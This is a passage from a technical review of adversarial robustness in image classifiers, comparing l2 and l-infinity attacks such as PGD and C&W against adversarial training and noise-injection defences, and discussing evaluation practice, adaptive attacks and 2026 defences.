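| PGD, targeted | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C&W, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The pixel detector detected every FGSM and PGD example but did no better than chance on the l2 examples, which change the picture too little for it to detect. The gradient detector detected nearly all the l2 examples and did worse on PGD. The results on ImageNet were similar, while on MNIST the pixel detector detected both l2 and l-infinity examples.

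Li and colleagues conclude that l2 adversarial examples are intrinsically different from normal pictures. But all their l2 attacks were minimum-norm attacks and both their l-infinity attacks had a fixed budget. They didn't try PGD in l2 or a minimum-norm attack in l-infinity, so the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the norm or the type of attack. Their explanation, that the attack stops near the boundary, would apply to a minimum-norm attack in any norm. "Intrinsically" is also too strong, because when they let the attacker target the detectors as well, a targeted version of DDN succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, and its average l2 perturbation only rose from 0.45 to 0.62.

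### How far robustness carries over

A guarantee in one norm implies little in the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) starts from the standard inequalities between norms. A perturbation's l2 norm is never smaller than its l-infinity norm, and the two are equal when only one pixel value changes. A network that makes no errors within an l-infinity radius of 0.031 could therefore still make one at an l2 distance just above 0.031, far below 0.83. Conversely, a guarantee up to an l2 distance of 0.83 covers an l-infinity radius of 0.83/√3072, or 0.015, about half the usual budget. This supports the claim by Araujo and colleagues that a perfect l-infinity defence need not protect against l2 attacks.

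In practice, adversarial training moves the decision boundary outside the training ball as well as inside it. L-infinity training raised accuracy against PGD in l2 from 0% to 37%, even though PGD's l2 examples already lay outside the l-infinity ball before training and, by the geometric argument, should not have been affected.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, measured this transfer with two stronger attacks, both versions of APGD. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with attacks in one norm at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the budgets in brackets.

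| Training attacks | Clean | l-infinity (8/255) | l2 (0.5) | l1 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |

Networks trained on l-infinity attacks scored only 9 points lower in l2 than networks trained on l2 attacks. They had almost no protection in l1, where an attacker can make large changes to a few values. In 2019, Croce and Hein wrote that l-infinity adversarial training did not make networks more robust to small perturbations in other norms. Their later results nearly match this claim for l1 but contradict it for l2.

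Croce and Hein also explain geometrically why robustness might extend beyond the balls used in training. Suppose a classifier makes no errors within an l-infinity radius of 8/255 or within an l1 radius of 12. The largest l2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of 0.22. But a linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, which can't enter the convex hull of the two balls (the smallest convex shape that contains both) without cutting into one of them. The largest l2 ball inside the hull has a radius of 0.62. Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by training networks with several pairs of l-infinity and l1 radii. The largest l2 ball inside the hull was about the same size for every pair, but the radius of the largest one inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had similar l2 robustness curves, as we would expect if robustness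 depended on the hull rather than the union.

### The choice of budgets

An l-infinity attack and an l2 attack can differ in strength even when their sets of allowed perturbations have equal volume. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, the l-infinity attack raises it by 0.031‖g‖₁ and the l2 attack by 0.83‖g‖₂. These increases are equal only when ‖g‖₁ is about 27 times ‖g‖₂. The ratio ranges from 1, when the gradient is zero for all but one input value, to 55, when it has the same magnitude for every input value. The l-infinity attack is therefore up to twice as strong as the l2 attack on some networks and much weaker on others.

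The budgets can also change which defence seems to transfer better. In the February comparison, l2 training transferred better than l-infinity training. Croce and Hein found the opposite. In their results, l2 training was 21 points behind l-infinity training in l-infinity, while l-infinity training was only 9 points behind l2 training in l2. Their networks and attacks were different, but they also used a smaller l2 budget, 0.5 instead of 0.83. Training with a larger l2 budget covers more of the l-infinity ball, and a smaller budget makes the l2 test easier for a network trained in l-infinity.

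In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, each at a range of sizes rather than a single budget, and tested them with 32 attacks. They chose each range so that training against the smallest perturbations would hardly affect accuracy on clean pictures, and the largest perturbations would either cut accuracy substantially or confuse people. Compared with l-infinity training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. This held at every size where l-infinity training helped, so the result doesn't depend on how one matches the two norms. Training against strong elastic distortions, which shift parts of the picture around, instead reduced accuracy against every other type of attack.

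Even with the budgets fixed, networks differ greatly in how much of their l-infinity robustness carries over to l2. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained on l-infinity attacks, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 3.0 in l2. For a 224 × 224 image, the l2 ball with the same volume as the l-infinity ball has radius 2.95, close to the 3.0 used. Accuracy under l2 attack ranged from 1.0% to 31.3%. Two of the networks scored 45.3% and 46.1% under l-infinity attack but 4.8% and 25.6% under l2 attack. Croce and Hein report a similar contrast between a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both from one earlier study. These scored 36.7% and 35.6% in l-infinity, but 15.6% and 40.1% in l2 with a budget of 2. The balls were the same for both networks in each comparison, so the overlap between the balls can't explain the difference.

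At much smaller budgets, models seem to rank similarly under the two norms. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 42 image encoders by one measure of robustness, using an l2 radius of 0.25 and an l-infinity radius of 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the budgets in the ImageNet test by Scionis and colleagues. The rank correlation between the norms was 0.97, where 1 means identical order. At larger distances, the order can change greatly. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues compared over whole robustness curves, the most robust in l-infinity ranked sixteenth in l2.

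### An l2 attack on an l2 defence

A mismatch of norms can explain why each kind of adversarial training did best against PGD in its own norm. It can't explain the C&W results, because the network trained on l2 attacks also scored 0% against C&W, which is an l2 attack. The training and the attack used the same norm, so the overlap between the l2 ball and another norm's ball is irrelevant.

The theorem also doesn't help a defender choose between noise and adversarial training, because it applies to any classifier that makes no errors within a ball, however the defender achieved that. Geometry may help explain why the noisy networks did better against PGD in l2 than in l-infinity, since Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, as an l2 ball does. But it can't explain why the network with uniform noise did better against C&W than against PGD in l2, since both attacks use the same norm.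 That difference must come from how the attacks search or how the researchers scored them.

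## Why noise undoes an attack that stops at the decision boundary

With the confidence parameter κ set to zero, C&W produces an adversarial example almost exactly on the decision boundary. A network that computes the same scores every time will keep misclassifying that example, but if the network draws fresh noise for each prediction, a tiny random change in the scores can restore the true label.

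### A worked example with a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and an attacker has moved a picture a distance t past it. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Noise parallel to the boundary can't change the label. Only the part at right angles to it matters, and that part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. The network therefore errs with probability

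P(error) = Φ(t/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For s = 0.25:

| Distance past the boundary | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.41 | 95% |
| 0.58 | 99% |

C&W stops at the decision boundary (t = 0), so it succeeds only half the time against a classifier that adds one random draw of noise to the image. If the image started 1.5 from the boundary, moving it 1.75 instead of 1.5, or 17% farther, raises the success rate from 50% to 84%. Moving it 2.08 raises the rate to 99%. A smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, gains nothing from the noise in this example, because the vote changes exactly where the original classifier's label does.

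The attacker can get the extra distance by raising κ. If the wrong class's logit gains g on the true class's per unit of distance, setting κ to g·t makes the attack stop a distance t past the boundary. EOT doesn't help on its own. With κ at zero, C&W with EOT looks for the nearest point where the wrong class's average lead is zero, and about half the noise draws there still give the true label.

PGD avoids this problem because it keeps raising the loss until it has used its whole budget. In an invented test set, 60% of the pictures lie 0.3 from a flat boundary and 40% lie 1.5 from it. PGD has an l2 limit of 0.83, as in the comparison by Araujo and colleagues, and C&W has no limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without noise of standard deviation 0.25.

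| Network | Clean | PGD l2 | C&W l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Noise, same boundary | 93 | 41 | 50 |

PGD moves the nearer pictures 0.53 past the boundary, where noise restores the true label less than 2% of the time, but it doesn't move the others far enough to reach the boundary. C&W moves every picture to the boundary and stops there. The noisy network therefore looks far better against C&W, although its boundary is in the same place. The example also shows how C&W can do worse with no distance limit than PGD does with a limit of 0.83, as happened on the real network with uniform noise.

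The measured scores roughly fit this account. An attack that always ended on the boundary would leave a noisy network with about half of its clean accuracy, and the six noisy networks in the February comparison kept between 39% and 61% of theirs under C&W. An attack that had not run long enough could give similar numbers, though, so the scores don't prove the account.

C&W may even stop short of the boundary. It keeps the closest image that fooled the network, and if the code checks each candidate on only one draw of the noise, some will succeed by luck. Among 60 candidates that each fool the network 10% of the time, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The attack records that image, lowers c and searches for a closer one. On a fresh draw of the noise, the recorded image has a 90% chance of failing.

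### Distance instead of success rate

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing defences. It says that evaluators should report the distance, not the success rate, for an attack without a distance limit. Such an attack should always succeed, if only by turning the picture into one of another class. In l-infinity, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey. Evaluators can report the mean or median distance, or state a threshold and count anything farther away as a failure.

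By this rule, adversarial training's scores of 0% against C&W carry almost no information, since the undefended network also scored 0%. Brendel and colleagues found a median l2 distance of about 0.7 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and the score would still be 0% if the distance were a tenth of that.

The zero accuracies would mean more if the C&W attack had a distance limit. Araujo and colleagues don't state one, and a limit near 0.83 is unlikely because a similar network kept some accuracy under distance-limited C&W. The 5.6% accuracy in their 2019 version is a little odd, since an attack without a limit should reduce accuracy to zero. It may come from stopping the attack after 40 steps, as accuracy was zero when they used 60. A limit several times larger than 0.83 would also produce zeros, so we can't rule one out from the scores alone.

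A generous limit wouldn't make the comparison valid, though. C&W left the network with uniform noise more accurate than PGD did within 0.83, which can only be a failure of the attack. Carlini and colleagues treat anything short of 100% success by an unlimited attack as a sign that it was applied incorrectly. They also suggest testing random defences by fixing the noise to a single draw and attacking again. If C&W then succeeds on every picture, the fresh draws explain its earlier failures; otherwise, something else is wrong with the attack.

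Distance and accuracy at a fixed limit can disagree even when both come from a perfect attack. Here are two invented robustness curves, with accuracy in per cent at each l2 limit:

| Defence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 40 |

At the usual perturbation limit of 0.5, A's accuracy under attack is 10 points higher than B's. B is better by median distance, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%, which is 1.0 for B and 0.75 for A. With no limit, both would have zero accuracy.

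For a single-draw classifier, the evaluator must also specify how often the network has to err for an attack at a given distance to count as successful. In the flat example, requiring a 50% error rate gives the same distance as for a network without noise, and requiring 99% adds 0.58 to that distance. Two papers that choose different rates could report quite different distances for the same network.

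The advantage of noise can be small when measured by distance. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared a noisy network with an adversarially trained one. With C&W's constant c at 0.4, the attack needed a distance of 0.63 for the noisy network and 0.57 for the adversarially trained one. This 11% difference is much smaller than success rates had suggested. The exact difference is uncertain because a single value of c doesn't give the minimum distance for either network.

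The checklist also covers this kind of asymmetry, where one defence is more robust against one attack and another defence against a different attack. Carlini and colleagues write that learning this is "not useful", especially if one of the attacks is weak. They recommend comparing defences under a single threat model, using the most successful attack on each picture. The February results allow only part of this comparison. Within an l2 distance of 0.83, PGD's scores are upper limits on each network's accuracy, and adding C&W could only lower them.

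### Noise that restores the true label

Cao and Gong (2017) had already based a defence on the same weakness in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They took an MNIST image of a zero and used C&W to make nine adversarial examples, one for each wrong digit. Around each example they sampled 10,000 points, changing every pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.3. For most of the examples, the network labelled more than half of those points as zero, the true class. This held for the l0, l2 and l-infinity versions of C&W.

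Cao and Gong's defence, region-based classification, samples points uniformly from a region around each incoming picture and returns the most common label. This makes it a smoothed classifier, built on a network that had ordinary training. The defender chooses the largest region that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean validation pictures. Targeted C&W attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on undefended and adversarially trained networks. But Cao and Gong had made the adversarial examples for the underlying network, without the vote, so these figures show how easily noise disrupts such examples and are weak evidence of how well the vote would resist an attack aimed at it. Their definition of robustness is a better test than this comparison, because it requires a defence to lower the success rate or increase the distance to the adversarial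 example, without making the other worse.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, ran a similar test on ImageNet that helps separate the effect of the norm from that of the attack type. They made 100 adversarial examples with each attack on an undefended network, then classified them after adding uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value. They also tried two non-random changes: storing colours with fewer bits, and applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours. BIM is PGD without the random start. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where there were two choices of target class.

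| Pictures | No defence | Noise | Fewer colours | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 64 | 68 | 65 |
| FGSM, l-infinity | 1 | 35 | 5 | 22 |
| BIM, l-infinity | 0 | 56 | 4 | 28 |
| C&W, l-infinity | 0 | 77–80 | 66–79 | 75–81 |
| C&W, l2 | 3–10 | 79–80 | 82–84 | 81–84 |

(Accuracy on the C&W examples exceeds clean accuracy, presumably because the attacks started from pictures that the network had classified correctly.)

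Noise restored the label about as often for C&W in l-infinity as for C&W in l2, and much less often for the two fixed-budget l-infinity attacks. The norm therefore doesn't explain why C&W's examples are fragile. The detection experiment by Li and colleagues lacked this comparison. The perturbations weren't of equal size, but that is part of the explanation, since a minimum-norm attack makes them as small as it can.

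Deterministic changes to the input also work. Rounding the colours undid most of the C&W examples and almost none of the others, and Dziedzic and Krishnan likewise found that random and deterministic changes protect about equally well. They call the range of noise levels that restores the true label the "recovery window". They found that it narrows as the adversarial example moves away from the original, so it is widest for an attack that minimises distance. The network's output is also unusually sensitive at adversarial examples near the original, where the gradient of the loss and its curvature are less stable than at clean pictures.

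### When the boundary isn't flat

In the flat example, noise restores the true label at most half the time. Cao and Gong, and Sharad and colleagues, found that it did so for most C&W examples, so real boundaries must curve in a way that favours the true class. This is plausible because the noise is much larger than the change the attack makes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a length of about 14, while C&W often moves the picture by less than 1, so the noisy copies land far from the small piece of boundary that the attack reached.

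Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the shape of these regions on CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from a clean image to its PGD adversarial example, and on average the wrong class overtook the true one 43% of the way along. PGD had gone more than twice as far as it needed to in that direction. When they moved sideways from the line, they mostly returned to the true class. They call the region an "adversarial cone", a narrow wedge of the wrong class surrounded by the right one.

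PGD's examples lay farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean pictures did, at an average l2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Adding noise to PGD's examples raised the true class's probability, but usually not enough to make it the highest. This is consistent with PGD not stopping at the boundary. But distance to the boundary can't fully explain the effect of noise, because clean pictures lay even closer to it and yet behaved differently when noise was added.

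Roth and colleagues used that difference in behaviour to detect attacks. Their test adds noise to a picture many times and measures how much each other class's score rises, on average, relative to the predicted class's score. It flags the picture if any of these gains is unusually large compared with clean pictures for the same pair of classes. A second, small classifier then uses the gains to predict the true class. On a wide ResNet, the test flagged 99.1% of PGD's examples and 0.2% of clean pictures, and the corrected predictions were right for 92.7% of the attacked pictures.

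C&W did better than PGD against this test. On a smaller network, the corrected accuracy was 92.9% for PGD in l2 and 77.9% for C&W. Roth and colleagues had calibrated the test on l-infinity PGD and suspected that calibrating it on l2 attacks would help. PGD's larger perturbations may also be easier to detect, since weakening them in another of their experiments made detection harder. So noise can be better at detecting one kind of attack and better at undoing the other.

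### Attacks that allow for the noise

All these defences did worse once the attacker took the noise into account. The attacker's simplest method is to continue past the boundary in the same direction. When Cao and Gong doubled the perturbations, the highest attack success rate on MNIST rose to 64%. Roth and colleagues attacked the noise test by running PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, which is EOT. Detection on the wide ResNet fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and corrected accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.0%.

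Sharad and colleagues attacked three randomised defences on ImageNet with EOT, with a substitute gradient for steps that have no useful gradient, or with both. The attacks defeated all three. Without noise, the researchers found confident adversarial examples at a normalised l2 distance below 0.02. The distance needed rose to more than 0.025 with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, and to more than 0.035 with noise of up to 0.2. Noise therefore increased the distance by at least a quarter at the lower level and at least three quarters at the higher one. The gain was real but modest compared with a drop in success rate from nearly 100% to 20%.

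Noise also slowed the attacks. On networks without noise, the target class reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. With the stronger noise and reduced colours, its probability was still below 0.05 after 20 iterations and took about 140 to reach 0.6. An evaluator who stopped at 20 would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly. For the same reason, 60 steps of C&W may have been too few against Araujo and colleagues' noisy networks.

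In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences that had all been published with some attempt at an adapted attack. One was the noise test of Roth and colleagues, which relied on every adversarial example sharing the peculiarities of those that standard attacks produce. An attacker need not produce examples of that kind. Tramèr and colleagues found no single method that worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that evaluators must tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

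### Rankings that change with the budget

Reporting accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.83 next to an unlimited C&W score compares two points on a robustness curve, one of them at an unknown distance. Scionis and colleagues argue that even stating the limit properly is not enough and that evaluators should compare whole curves. They used AutoAttack to rank defended networks at ten limits. The order changed in both l-infinity and l2, with all ten ImageNet networks moving at least two places. In l-infinity, only one pair of curves crossed beyond the usual limit, so most of the changes in that norm probably occurred at smaller limits.

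Accuracy at a single l2 limit isn't enough to compare two CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking changes with the limit. At a limit of 0.5, a network trained only on l-infinity attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, and one trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks kept 58.9%. At larger limits, the second network is more accurate. Scionis and colleagues score each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against attack limit, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that matches the most robust real network for each picture. The second network scored slightly higher, at 60.4% to 59.5%.

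The area also has a drawback, because it gives weight to distances a defender may not care about. For example, a defender who is sure that attackers will stay within 0.5 is better off with the first network. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and advise users to check where along the curve they need robustness.

Curves also make it easier to judge results from weak attacks, because more effort by the attacker can only lower a curve. If a new defence's curve under a quick attack is below an older defence's curve under a thorough one, the new defence is worse at every distance, and the evaluator can stop testing. A high curve from a quick attack is inconclusive, because a thorough attack might lower it.

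## Noisy networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and how hard they were attacked

Rafael Pinot, Laurent Meunier, Alexandre Araujo and four others tested noise injection in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), before the CIFAR-10 comparison of February 2020. On CIFAR-10, their noisy networks beat adversarial training against both PGD and C&W. Their ImageNet results, reported in an appendix, showed the asymmetry. They also proved that noise limits how much accuracy any attack can remove.

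### A limit on the accuracy lost

A noisy network gives each picture a probability distribution over labels. If the defender adds Gaussian noise to the picture, the network's input is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the original. An attacker who adds δ to the picture shifts this Gaussian by δ. If the original and shifted Gaussians mostly overlap, each label must have a similar probability before and after the attack.

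Pinot's team measured how far apart the clouds are with the Rényi divergence. For distributions with densities p and q, it is

D(p, q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log ∫ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z))^λ dz

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The order λ, a number above 1, sets how much weight goes to points that are far more likely under p than under q. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the divergence between the two clouds is at most

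ε = λΔ² / (2s²)

where Δ is the largest l2 distance by which the attacker can move the values that receive the noise. For input noise, Δ is just the l2 limit on the perturbation. For noise at a hidden layer, it depends on how much the earlier layers amplify the perturbation. The later layers don't matter, because no computation on two random quantities can make their distributions easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality).

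A second theorem turns this into a limit on accuracy:

accuracy lost ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[ e^(−H) ]

H is the entropy of the labels that the network gives a clean picture. It is zero if every draw gives the same label and grows as the labels vary more. Stronger noise lowers ε but raises H, so the defender can't improve the bound indefinitely by adding noise.

The bound covers every possible attack, but it is too loose to support the accuracies the team measured. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and their l-infinity budget was 0.06. A perturbation that uses the whole budget on all 3,072 values has an l2 norm of 3.3. ε is smallest when λ is close to 1, and even then it is about 22. That makes e^(−ε) practically zero, so the theorem does not rule out a loss of all the accuracy. The bound is also loose for tiny perturbations. If a network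 gives a clean picture one label in 90% of noise draws and another in 10%, the bound allows a loss of 28 points even when the attacker changes nothing.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, gave a simpler bound. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For input noise and an l2 limit of α,

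accuracy lost ≤ 2Φ(α/2s) − 1

The limit is zero when α is zero. The loss reaches the limit if the boundary is flat and the attacker moves the picture from α/2 on the right side to α/2 on the wrong side. With α and s both at 0.5, the loss is at most 38 points. Pinot and colleagues report a guaranteed accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 at that α, which is 0.25 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. At an l2 norm of 3.3, this bound is also useless because it allows a loss of 99.9 points.

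### Results on the two datasets

The table gives the main results from *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, as accuracy in per cent. The noise levels are standard deviations on the −1 to 1 scale, so they are half as large on the 0 to 1 scale. The noisy networks make each prediction from a single draw of noise, and the attacks averaged gradients over 80 draws.

| Network | Clean | PGD l-infinity | C&W l2 |
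|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise of 0.32 | 87.6 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise of 0.5 | 82.4 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.9 | 23.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 62.5 | 6.1 | 30.1 |

On CIFAR-10, noise injection did better than adversarial training against both PGD and C&W, and its lead was larger against PGD, which is the opposite of the asymmetry. But the 46.8% for adversarial training in the C&W column probably comes from a fixed-budget attack, so that column doesn't compare the two defenses under the same conditions.

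On ImageNet, the noisy network's accuracy was 18 points lower than the adversarially trained network's against PGD and 20 points higher against C&W. The adversarially trained network came from earlier work by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. Pinot's team don't state the PGD budget for this test. Under C&W, the noisy network kept 48% of its clean accuracy, close to the 50% we would expect if most of C&W's examples lay on the decision boundary.

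The team also ran the elastic-net attack (EAD), a variant of C&W that penalises the l1 norm of the perturbation as well as the l2 norm. The noisy ImageNet network kept 25.5% accuracy under EAD, and the adversarially trained one kept 9.7%. Noise had a similar advantage against a minimum-norm attack in a different norm, which is further evidence that the type of attack matters more than the norm.

### Was the first attack weak?

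An undefended CIFAR-10 network should have almost no accuracy left after a white-box PGD attack at the usual budget, but Pinot's team report 38.4%. The February 2020 comparison used the same architecture, the same number of steps and nearly the same budget. Its undefended network scored 0%, and its network with Gaussian noise scored 23%, about 36 points lower than Pinot's team reported.

PGD failed even on a network without noise, so something was wrong with the attack or its settings, and the same problem probably inflated the noisy networks' scores too. The steps were long enough to use the budget, unlike those in the 2019 version of Araujo and colleagues' paper. Twenty steps of 0.006 can move a pixel value by 0.12, enough to cross the whole permitted range.

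Accuracy also fell sharply as PGD took more steps. With Laplace noise of 0.32, it was 75.0% after 10 steps, 66.5% after 15 and 57.6% after 20. It was still falling by almost two points per step when the attack stopped, so a longer attack would very likely have eliminated the 12-point lead over adversarial training.

With C&W, more steps usually raised accuracy instead, which a better attack should not do. Accuracy on the same network rose from 47.2% after 20 steps to 49.9% after 50 and 52.0% after 60. We would expect this if C&W uses the extra steps to find examples closer to the decision boundary, because their perturbations are smaller and noise restores the true label more often.

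The weakest noise, Laplace noise of 0.01, changes a typical pixel by about one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. Against PGD, it raised accuracy only from 38.4% for the undefended network to 38.9%, but against 60 steps of C&W, it raised accuracy from 3.4% to 31.3%. With only 20 steps of C&W, the same network scored 18.4%. Noise this faint is unlikely to have made the network much more robust, so most of the gain against C&W must come from the fragility of its examples.

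If PGD was also weak on ImageNet, the noisy network's true accuracy within the attack's budget is even lower than 6.1%. The size of adversarial training's lead is less certain, because a stronger attack could also lower its 23.9% accuracy.

### How many draws an attacker needs

Pinot's team acknowledge that attacks with many more than 80 draws per gradient would weaken their results. Most evaluators use fewer draws, and *Stochastic Security* puts the usual number at around 10 to 30.

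In 2018, Cihang Xie and colleagues published a defence that randomly transforms each picture, and wrote that it made networks much more robust to white-box and black-box attacks. Attackers later overcame it by applying the same transformations during the attack, according to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). That paper also cites Gao and colleagues (2022) for the conclusion that randomness in many defences doesn't help against a white-box attacker.

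The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradient varies between them. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the standard formula. Let μ be the true average gradient and V the average squared distance of a single draw's gradient from μ. If the attacker averages K independent draws, the expected squared error is

E‖estimate − μ‖² = V/K

Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws. The error must also be small compared with μ, so the useful ratio is V/(K‖μ‖²). If μ is tiny because the gradients from different draws point in unrelated directions, K must be very large.

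Ye and colleagues measured how well the gradients agree on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 32 draws of noise for each. They used the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.43 for an adversarially trained network with noise simply added, and 0.001 for their own defence before they added a filter.

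If we assume all the gradients are equally long, we can use these cosines to estimate roughly how many draws an attacker needs. With 20 draws, the squared error is about 7% of ‖μ‖² for plain noise, but more than 50 times ‖μ‖² for the new defence. An attacker would need roughly 16,000 draws per step to estimate the new defence's gradient as accurately as 20 draws estimate the gradient under plain noise. On a network that behaves like the one with plain noise, 80 draws should be plenty, which is another reason to think that the number of draws wasn't the main problem in 2019.

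A tiny average gradient doesn't prove that the network is fragile. The averaged loss may really be almost flat, so that even a perfect gradient estimate would help the attacker little. To test for fragility, evaluators can increase the number of noise draws until accuracy stops falling, and try attacks that don't depend on the network's gradients.

### Repeated attempts and fixed noise

An attacker can also exploit the randomness by resubmitting a picture until the network gets it wrong, which requires seeing the network's labels but not its gradients. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

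Suppose a network always labels half its pictures correctly and labels each of the others correctly on 90% of draws of the noise. Its accuracy is 95% if the attacker has one attempt per picture, 67% with 10 attempts and about 50% with 50. If the defender draws the noise once and reuses it for every prediction, accuracy stays at about 95% however often the attacker resubmits the pictures. But any picture the fixed network misclassifies will fool it every time.

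Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and grouping the results into votes. Voting reduces the weakness by making the label more stable. But even with 100 copies per vote, the random version became less accurate than the fixed version as the number of attempts grew.

They then fixed the noise in three published defences and attacked the fixed-noise and random-noise versions of each with PGD. The two versions of a smoothed classifier had about the same accuracy once each vote used around five copies. Results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise and then cleans the picture with an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural a picture looks). They conclude that the measured robustness of these defences comes from voting or cleaning rather than from fresh randomness.

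The third defence, DiffPure, fits this conclusion less well. It adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three gave 88%, the same as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues say that most of the robustness comes from cleaning the image, since the version with one fixed pattern keeps about three quarters of it. The 21-point gap between that version and fresh noise could have two explanations. It may be harder to find one perturbation that works for three patterns, or the attack may have failed to average over them. An attacker who knows all three patterns can compute the exact average from three gradients per step, so testing that attack would help settle the question.

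### Noise defences in 2026

Two defences from 2026 report more than 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks with the usual budget of 8/255. Neither was tested with a minimum-norm attack, so the results don't show whether the asymmetry persists. (The attack that Ye and colleagues call "CW-PGD" is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin as its loss.)

Ye and colleagues freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network, insert small trainable functions before the activations, and train these functions on attacked pictures with Gaussian noise. When the network predicts, they add a single draw of noise and pass the picture 50 times through a bilateral filter, which smooths it while preserving edges.

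In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) build a network whose artificial neurons are rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment over several steps. The randomness comes from the vectors' starting positions. They train the network without adversarial training, first to predict one altered view of a picture from another and then to classify.

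The table gives accuracy in per cent. Randomised AutoAttack is a version of AutoAttack for noisy networks that runs two forms of APGD instead of the usual four attacks. Square is a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the true class's score.

| Attack | DIGN | Oscillatory predictive learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| PGD with EOT | 79.6 | 76.1 |
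| Randomised AutoAttack, 20 draws | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| Square | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| PGD without noise, simplified filter gradient | 75.8 | – |
| PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 | – | 70.6 |

Against DIGN, two attacks with less information left accuracy about 4 points lower than PGD with the exact gradient and 20 draws did. Square used no gradients, and the other attack switched the noise off and treated the filter as if it had no effect on the gradient. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the noise or the gradient, so these results suggest that the exact gradient is misleading. Ye and colleagues, however, take the similar scores under Square, the simplified attack and AutoAttack as support for the defence.

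Averaging over more draws also strengthened the attack. Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, the most the researchers tried. With the filter, it fell by less than a point over the same range. The filter may make the network more robust, or it may make the gradient less useful however many draws the attacker averages.

The noise probably helps through its interaction with the trained functions. The original network scored 47.0% under AutoAttack, and adding plain noise lowered this to 39.0%. With the trained functions and noise but no filter, accuracy was 70.0%, and it fell to 37.4% without the noise. The functions may have learned to use the noise to withstand attacks, or to make gradients vary between draws. A test with one fixed noise pattern, like those by Lucas and colleagues, would help distinguish these explanations.

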